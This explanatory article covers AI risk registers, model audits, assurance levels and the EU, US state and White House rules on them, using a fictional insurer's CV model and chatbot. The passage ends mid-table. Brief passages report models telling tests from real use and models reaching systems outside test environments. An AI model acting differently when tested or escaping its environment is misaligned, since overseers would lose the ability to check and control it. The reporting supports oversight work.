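# Risk registers and model audits for AI systems in organisations

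## What a risk register and a model audit are

A risk register is an organisation's running record of what could go wrong, with an owner, a rating, a set of controls and a review date for each risk. A model audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, and often of the controls around it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Companies that develop AI models use both, as do employers, banks and public bodies that buy their AI systems from someone else.

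The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public bodies, defines a risk as a potential future event that affects an organisation's objectives. "The model ranks qualified women below less qualified men, and we reject them" is therefore a risk that someone can rate and manage, while "bias" on its own is only a topic. A control is any measure meant to make such an event less likely or less harmful, such as a software filter on a chatbot's answers or a person reading an application before rejecting it. The toolkit tells teams to revisit their register entries throughout a system's life, because data, models and uses all change.

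Definitions of an audit differ mainly in how much they require of the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The definition in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) requires the auditor to be independent, so it excludes developers' checks of their own work, however thorough.

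### One risk, from the register to the audit and back

A fictional insurer with offices in London and New York uses two AI systems. The first is a CV-screening model, which its data scientists trained on the firm's past hiring decisions. The model scores each job application, and recruiters choose whom to interview from the highest-scoring applicants. The second is a customer-service agent, which answers policyholders' questions in a chat window and can act for them, for instance by opening a claim. The insurer built the agent on a language model that it buys from an AI company. It chooses the agent's instructions, documents and permissions, but it cannot look inside the model.

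One entry in the insurer's register concerns gaps in employment. The CV model may give low scores to people who have taken time out of work, many of them mothers or people recovering from illness, and the firm may lose good candidates and break discrimination law. The head of recruitment owns this risk. The insurer rates the inherent risk, the risk before any controls, as high. As a control, a recruiter reads every application that falls below the model's cut-off before the rejection goes out. Because of this check, the head of recruitment rates the residual risk, the risk that remains, as medium, which is the highest level the board has agreed to accept.

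The medium rating is fair only if the recruiters read the applications. If they click through them instead, the insurer is mistaking a high risk for a medium one, and nobody can tell from the register alone. So the insurer's auditors draw 100 rejections from each office and check in the system log whether a recruiter opened the application before confirming the decision. Suppose recruiters in London opened 97 of the 100, while those in New York opened 31 and confirmed the rest in batches at the end of the day. The auditors report that the control operates in London but not in New York.

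After that finding, the head of recruitment puts the residual rating back to high. This is above the level the board accepts, so the insurer must act. It changes the software so that no rejection can be sent until a recruiter has opened the application and typed a reason, and the auditors draw a new sample three months later. Other entries in the register may also need review. For example, if the insurer relies on staff to read conversations that the customer-service agent has flagged as doubtful, it now has reason to check whether they do.

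The register also shaped the audit. The auditors tested the recruiters' reading because a whole step in the rating depended on it. Professionals call this risk-based auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the head of internal audit bases the audit plan on the organisation's risks, instead of visiting each department in turn, and the board approves the plan. Auditors who examine only the risks in the register will miss any that nobody thought to list, so competent auditors also check whether the register is complete.

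A company can keep a risk register and still leave known problems unfixed. In 2017, attackers broke into the American credit-reporting company Equifax. According to Gomez and colleagues, investigators found that Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, which the attackers exploited. An auditor who had read only the paperwork might have been satisfied. This was a single breach that did not involve AI, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

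### Evaluation, validation, audit and certification

People often use these four words interchangeably, and suppliers have some reason to let them, because a company that has run a test can then sound as though it has passed an audit.

An evaluation, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For the CV model, testers might take 1,000 applications, insert a two-year gap into each and record how far the scores fall. Somebody else then has to decide whether the drop is acceptable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model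 will behave with customers than it looks.

Validation is expert checking that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. The term comes from banking. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators, divides validation into examining whether the design is sound, comparing the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model once it is in use. The CV model's design is questionable because a model trained on past hiring decisions learns whom the firm used to hire, and those may not be the people who would do the job well. Its outputs are also hard to compare with outcomes, because the firm never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. The guidance asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to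 stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

The same guidance distinguishes validation from internal audit. Where a bank's internal auditors take part, they examine whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not repeat the validators' work. At the insurer, a validator would check whether the CV model's scores are any good, and an internal auditor would check whether someone competent had validated the model and whether the firm had acted on the findings. Model audits in the AI field often also include direct tests of the model.

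Researchers also disagree about what "audit" means. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a largely retrospective, somewhat punitive check on a system's outcomes. They prefer "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built and run, and that aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. The broader usage suits a risk register better because so many of a register's controls are things that people do.

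Certification is narrower still. A certifier compares an organisation or product with a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. Gomez and colleagues note that leading AI developers hold security credentials such as SOC 2 and certificates for standards published by ISO, an international standards body. SOC 2 is strictly an accountant's report on a service company's controls. These credentials support particular technical claims. The insurer's language-model supplier may well have both, but the insurer would still not know from them whether its own agent misstates what a policy covers.

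### Who does the checking

Auditors classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the organisation. In a first-party review, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party review, a customer or someone else with a direct interest examines a supplier, as when the insurer sends its own specialists to question the company that sells it the language model. In a third-party review, an outside body with no stake in the system or the result does the examining. A customer of modest size can seldom examine a large AI supplier in much depth, which also affects audits of whatever the customer builds on the supplier's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) can be fully credible only if somebody has audited the model itself.

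The label "third-party" needs checking because it can cover auditors who work for the organisation being audited. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would include employees on other teams. In the strict sense, an independent third-party audit requires an auditor from outside the organisation.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, uses a different numbering for roles inside the organisation. It divides responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line runs the operation and owns its risks; at the insurer, this is the recruitment team and the customer service managers. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and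 reports to the board.

| Reviewer | Party | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment manager checking the CV model's results | First | First |
| The insurer's risk team validating the CV model | First | Second |
| The insurer's internal auditors | First | Third |
| The insurer's specialists examining the language-model supplier | Second | Usually second |
| Outside audit firm with no stake in the result | Third | None: an external provider |

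The risk team and the internal auditors are both separate from the recruiters, but they answer to different people. Second-line specialists take part in management's decisions, and the IIA holds that they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. To protect internal auditors, it prescribes that the board hires and dismisses their head, approves their plan and can meet the head without managers present. The auditors must also have free access to people and data, and must decline to give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for. If the insurer's internal auditors had helped to design the recruiters' reading step, somebody else would have to test it.

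In practice, one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties, which the IIA allows and small firms often need. Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) explains that the IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept its core structure. *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by the risk-management software seller Protecht, objects that the revision and a companion statement invite internal auditors to do work that risk teams commonly do, and that the proposed safeguards don't resolve the old worry about people reviewing their own work. The lines also don't always share their findings, so an audit finding may never reach the risk register. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which only 9% reported a mature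 arrangement for coordinating their assurance work.

### Assurance, limited and reasonable

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a claim about a system or its controls is true. The IIA's glossary uses the word for a statement intended to raise confidence. Such a statement doesn't always produce justified confidence, since a well-presented report may make readers confident without giving them good grounds.

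Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that recruiters reviewed the rejected applications as the policy requires. For limited assurance, they do less, relying mostly on enquiries and a broad look at the figures, and conclude only that they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Neither level gives certainty. At the insurer, auditors giving limited assurance might read the procedure, interview the head of recruitment and look at a few cases from London, then honestly report that they had found no problem. Finding the problem in New York takes more detailed work, such as checking the sample of 100 rejections from each office against the log.

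The amount of work behind an audit's conclusion is a separate question from who did the work. Under the IIA's definitions, internal auditors may give limited or reasonable assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. An outside firm may also give only limited assurance after a brief engagement. Brundage and colleagues apply this idea to frontier AI developers with a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit.

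### Where the practice comes from

AI governance took these tools from older fields. Gomez and colleagues date internal auditing to the 1930s and the IIA to 1941. Risk management became a discipline in the later twentieth century, above all in finance, and gave rise to enterprise risk management, which handles an organisation's risks together instead of department by department. Protecht traces the three lines to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator observed that many firms already worked with "three lines of defence". The IIA published its own version in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020 (IIA, 2020). American bank regulators issued their best-known guidance on managing and validating models in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing.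 If the insurer were a bank, its CV model could fall within that guidance, but its customer-service agent would not. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the auditors' scheme to AI, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) also drew on it.

### Whether others should rely on an organisation's own auditors

The insurer's board has good reason to listen to its internal auditors, who work for it and can open the logs. They do not work for a rejected applicant in New York, a regulator or a policyholder, which raises the question of whether people outside an organisation should rely on assurance from its own auditors.

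Those who think so point out that internal auditors know the systems and the staff, can return a month later, and can see material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Its members would bear the cost and exposure of any stricter rule, but the argument about access does not depend on who makes it.

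Critics of internal audits point first to incentives, since the organisation pays the auditors' salaries. Schuett, who argues for the internal audit function, warns that senior management can capture it. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem as companies "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries. Yet outside auditors often depend on the auditee for their fees too, and they commonly see less of the system. Resolving the dispute therefore requires evidence about what each kind of auditor finds and misses, and whether the organisation then changes anything.

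## What laws and voluntary commitments require

No general law in the European Union or the United States makes every organisation that uses AI keep a risk register, and most such organisations need no outside audit. The legal duties fall mainly on companies that build AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and on the few that build the most capable general-purpose models. Six technology companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. This was the position in December 2026:

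| Rule | Who must act | Risk record | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: listed uses such as hiring | Developer of the system | Documented risk management system | None: the developer assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometric systems | Developer of the system | The same | Approved outside body, unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
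| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | Developer or manufacturer | The same | Depends on the safety law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Developer of the model | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | External evaluation under a voluntary code, with exceptions | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Not compulsory | January 2026 |
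| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Not compulsory | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Annual independent audit | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls | External auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

Narrower rules may still apply to an ordinary company. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, so the insurer's New York office must find out whether its CV model is one of them. American regulators' guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, applies to banks.

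### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, either because of what people use them for or because they are part of a regulated product. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking among the high-risk uses. Its example of a high-risk product is robot-assisted surgery.

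Most of the duties fall on the "provider", meaning the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate how serious these risks are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimate as experience comes in. It must also adopt measures against the risks, and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

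The Act does not use the phrase "risk register", but a well-kept register would hold most of what Article 9 requires. A register covering only the company's own losses would not be enough, because Article 9 concerns harm to people. In the insurer's entry on employment gaps, Article 9 covers discrimination against applicants but not the loss of good candidates.

The EU's AI Act can apply to the insurer even though London and New York are outside the EU. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law applies to any provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is established. If the insurer opened a Dublin office and screened applicants there with its CV model, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, because its own data scientists built the model. Its customer-service agent would not be high-risk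 merely for answering questions about policies, but it would have to make clear to policyholders that they were dealing with an AI. An AI system that priced life or health insurance would be high-risk.

An organisation that uses somebody else's high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act and has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This assessment is a kind of risk record, and it can refer to a data protection assessment that the organisation has already done.

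#### The postponement

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

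If a provider follows these "harmonised" standards, its system is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not create this presumption.

The amended law also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market or into service, so later units of an unchanged design are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

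This could give the insurer a reason to delay a repair that its own register requires. If it began screening Dublin applicants before 2 December 2027 and did not change the model's design, the high-risk duties would not apply to the model. Retraining the model later so that it stopped penalising employment gaps might count as a significant change and make all those duties apply at once. Discrimination law would still apply, regardless of the model's age.

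A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. It must document that conclusion before release, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption, so a model that scores job applicants is unlikely to qualify.

### When an outside body must assess the system

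The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a "conformity assessment" before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For every listed category except biometrics, Article 43, which Springlex reproduces, prescribes "internal control", meaning that the provider assesses itself without an outside body. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) incorrectly reports that AI for underwriting loans or deciding eligibility for benefits must undergo an external assessment.

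artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* contains that procedure. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after release match the documentation. Annex VI does not require the people who do this to be independent of those who built the system. The insurer's data scientists could therefore assess their own CV model, and the law would not oblige the firm to involve its internal auditors, let alone an outside firm.

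A stricter rule applies to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, their providers can choose between internal control and assessment by a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. They have this choice only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications. Most of the standards are still missing, so these providers may have to use a notified body.

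For AI in products such as medical devices, the product's safety law determines who does the assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment preserves that option, but only for manufacturers that also apply standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this dependence on product law because the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. A product's traditional hazards may be a poor guide to how its AI component could fail.

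National authorities can check a self-assessment afterwards by demanding the documentation. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems directly, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the European Union's amendments, the office can order access to these systems and appoint independent auditors to help it.

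Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society and pay for an independent audit every year. When regulators examine an AI system built into one of these services, they start with these assessments and audits.

The Digital Services Act sets unusually exact rules on auditor independence. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the preceding 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. The same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules address conflicts of interest from consultancy work and long relationships, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

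#### What a supplier must hand over

A company can't assess a system properly if its supplier withholds necessary information. When a provider builds a high-risk system with someone else's model or software, the provider and supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The 2026 amendment introduced fines for failing to make this agreement. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

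This rule would help the insurer if it rebuilt its CV screening on the language model it buys. It does not help with the customer-service agent, because that system is not high-risk, so any right to examine the supplier's testing for the agent has to come from the contract.

### General-purpose models and the EU code

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and developers have risked fines for breaches since August 2026, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

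The Act does not require these developers to commission an audit. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail, and companies may sign it to show how they will comply. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. Senior executives own the risks and are responsible for supporting and monitoring how the company manages them. A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees this work. Separately, somebody such as a head of internal audit must give the board, or a similarly independent body, assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. Under the code, an internal audit function or its equivalent should support that person, with outside assurance "as appropriate".

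The code is firmer on testing. Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early and could not find any. If they found none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Kahn notes that they must also give external evaluators free access to their models.

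An external evaluation under the code is not an audit. Evaluators might establish that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in most of their tests, yet not learn whether the company followed its own release procedure or whether managers overruled a warning. Under the code, those checks fall to whoever is responsible for assurance, who may be an employee.

Signing the code also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's timeline notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

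### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate the largest frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such risks by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover how the company measures dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, governs the process internally and uses third parties to assess the risks.

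The company must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

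None of this requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 53 sets no test of independence for the third parties it mentions. The law relies on disclosure, which lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

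Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In an analysis that month, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. The federal government might still obstruct such laws. Kahn reported in January 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order meant to crack down on states that regulate AI themselves, but that the administration had not yet proposed a national standard.

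The insurer is not a frontier developer, so none of the three laws binds it, but they may still help it. If its language-model supplier is large enough, the insurer can read the supplier's framework and risk summaries without negotiating for them, and can record in its own register which risks the supplier claims to control.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Early reports called Musk's business xAI, but the White House now lists it as SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

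Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the Accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, and guard against unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
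3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The four layers are close to the IIA's three lines with an outside auditor added. The internal team would report to the board committee, as internal auditors do. But it would not have to be independent of management, so a company could staff it with second-line specialists. The findings would go to the board, with no duty to publish them, whereas California requires large developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments.

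The Accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December. Each would also announce by that date how it planned to introduce the technical controls, and would have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board is less firm. Each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

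Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pact sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before any auditing had begun. Missing the deadline would also have no legal consequences. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the pact carries no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

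#### Who counts as an auditor

The Accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define an assessor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree a scope that left out the main risks, and customers might still read a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same trade, also calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones.

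Both critics have an interest in how AI audits are regulated. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason to be wary of the proposed remedy, particularly if it would exclude small research groups that test models well but have never sought accreditation. But it does not refute the complaint, since the Digital Services Act shows that legislators can define a test of independence when they want one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, is also working on standards for auditing frontier developers, and Brundage told Kahn that it does not intend to conduct audits itself.

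#### The case for a voluntary approach

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the administration prefers cooperation to regulation and that the vice president praised this choice at the signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised not to stifle the technology. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

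Speed is a better argument for a voluntary scheme than any of these. If the signatories keep to their dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, a year before the Illinois audits begin. The EU passed a detailed law in 2024 and then had to postpone much of it, partly because the standards were not ready. A voluntary scheme can also change its methods as models change, without waiting for a legislature.

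The drawback is that the companies can change the scheme to suit themselves, and a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor or leave the scheme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". The text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. In the meantime, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

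## Building the register and keeping it current

Work on the register starts with an AI inventory, a list of every AI system the organisation builds, buys or uses, because an organisation cannot manage the risks of a system it has forgotten about. For each system, the inventory lists the purpose, the supplier, the known limits, the people it affects and somebody who can answer questions about it. Each entry in the risk register refers to a system in the inventory.

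### Finding the AI

The insurer's managers would name the CV model and the customer-service agent straight away. They might forget the automatic meeting summaries that came with an update to the video-call software, and might not know that an outside recruitment agency uses AI to shortlist candidates for them. A claims handler might be pasting medical letters into a free chatbot to save time. Auditors call this last case "shadow AI", which means staff using AI tools without the IT department's approval.

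The simplest method is to ask every department once a year what it uses. The US Department of Agriculture built its inventory this way and counted 82 AI uses in operation. The USDA Office of Inspector General concluded in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that nobody could verify the list as complete or accurate, because it relied solely on what the people running the systems reported. The department agreed to add an AI checklist to all its IT purchases. Its chief AI officer will approve or refuse each purchase after checking whether the system is in the inventory and whether somebody has assessed its likely impact.

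A purchasing check would catch the insurer's next contract, but it would miss the free chatbot and the software update. To find those, the insurer can check expense claims and the web services that staff computers connect to, and ask suppliers what AI they have added or use on its behalf. It can also ask staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if the insurer promises not to punish anyone for a first disclosure.

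The register has to include systems that nobody has assessed yet. *Internal controls and governance 2026* (Audit Office of NSW, 2026) examined ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia, with heavy or promising uses of AI. All ten had an AI register, but four recorded only the uses that had gone through the state's formal assessment. Managers at those four could not use the register to find unassessed systems, which is one of the main reasons for having one.

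A published inventory may be shorter than the internal one. The US tax agency had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of these, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were still research projects.

### The team and its questions

No single department knows enough to list an AI system's risks. The UK government's toolkit recommends a mixed team, ideally led by an "AI governance officer" who oversees how the organisation uses AI. The other members are senior leaders, data teams, the engineers who build the systems, security staff, lawyers, experts in the business area and end users. One person may fill several of these roles. At the insurer, the most useful member might be a New York recruiter, who could have told the team about the batch rejections.

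The toolkit sorts risks into nine categories:

- financial
- legal and regulatory compliance
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning whether people can challenge a result and have harm put right
- technical robustness
- security
- people and the environment

Each category comes with questions. One fairness question is whether any variable in the data could stand in for a legally protected characteristic. In the CV model, an employment gap could stand in for sex or disability. Under contestability, the team would have to work out how a rejected applicant could challenge a score the firm never discloses. For the customer-service agent, the robustness questions include what the firm would do if a supplier's component failed.

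A team that divides the questions among its members should read the whole list first, because the published guidance often puts the first questions for a category under the previous category's heading. For example, the question of what fairness would look like is under the transparency heading, so a lawyer who took only the questions under "Fairness" would miss it.

#### Looking beyond the questionnaire

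A questionnaire only covers what its writers thought of. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the organisation SaferAI for developers of the most capable models, recommends starting with published taxonomies such as the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of known AI risks. Under the framework, a developer should leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and should record why. The framework also recommends "open-ended red teaming", in which testers inside and outside the company look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list of risks. The insurer could do this on a small scale by giving six call-centre workers an afternoon to try to make the customer-service agent misbehave.

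The team should also read the organisation's complaints and incident records and look up public reports of failures in similar systems. It should interview the system's users individually rather than in a meeting, since few recruiters will admit in front of their manager that they skip a check. The team should hold a separate session on deliberate misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI. At the insurer, for example, a fraudster might get the agent to open a claim in another customer's name.

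Some risks lie mostly with a supplier. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that each organisation take on the assessments for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the supply chain. The insurer cannot find out how its supplier trained the language model, but it knows its own policies, so it is the right party to assess whether the agent misstates them.

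#### How many risks to keep

The UK toolkit tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely they seem. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a Singaporean framework for AI agents, suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies. This filter keeps speculation out of the register, but it would also remove risks peculiar to one firm. For example, researchers are unlikely to study how the insurer's agent handles the exclusions in the insurer's travel policy.

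A team can use both approaches at different stages. It can first collect ideas freely, then add those with a plausible route to harm to the register and keep the rest on a separate list, with the reasons for discarding them. Being hard to measure is a poor reason to discard a risk, and Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure.

### Writing an entry

A useful entry describes the risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. The cause suggests where a preventive control could go, staff can watch for the event and count it, and the consequence shows who would be hurt and how badly. The entry also records the owner, ratings, controls, review date and next action, along with evidence that the controls work.

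The insurer's entry on employment gaps might look like this, in a poor version and a better one:

| Field | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Bias | The CV model learned from past hiring decisions, so it may give low scores to people with gaps in employment. Recruiters may then reject capable applicants, many of them mothers or people recovering from illness. Those applicants lose a fair chance of a job, and the firm loses good candidates and may break discrimination law. |
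| System | AI | CV-screening model, London and New York |
| Owner | IT | Head of recruitment, who can suspend the model |
| Rating before controls | Blank | High |
| Control | Human in the loop | Since 16 November 2026, the software has blocked each rejection until a recruiter opens the application and types a reason. |
| Evidence | Blank | Before the change, recruiters had opened 97 of 100 sampled applications in London and 31 of 100 in New York. Nobody has tested the new control yet. |
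| Rating after controls | Medium | High, which is above the board's limit |
| Next action | Monitor | Internal auditors sample both offices again by 16 February 2027. |
| Review | Annual | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the firm retrains the model, changes the cut-off score or adds an office |

Nobody could use the poor entry to decide what to do next, although it is true that the model may well be biased and that a human is in the loop. Its medium rating also relies on a control that was failing in New York. The better entry keeps the rating at high until somebody has tested the new control. That test will have to check the reasons recruiters type as well as whether they opened the application, because a recruiter in a hurry can open it and type "not suitable" without reading it.

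The second entry concerns wrong answers from the customer-service agent:

| Field | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hallucination | The agent's document store still holds old policy wordings, and its language model sometimes fills gaps with plausible guesses. It may tell a policyholder that a loss is covered when it is not. The policyholder may then pay for repairs that the firm refuses to refund, and the firm may face complaints and compensation claims. |
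| System | Chatbot | Customer-service agent, built on a bought-in language model |
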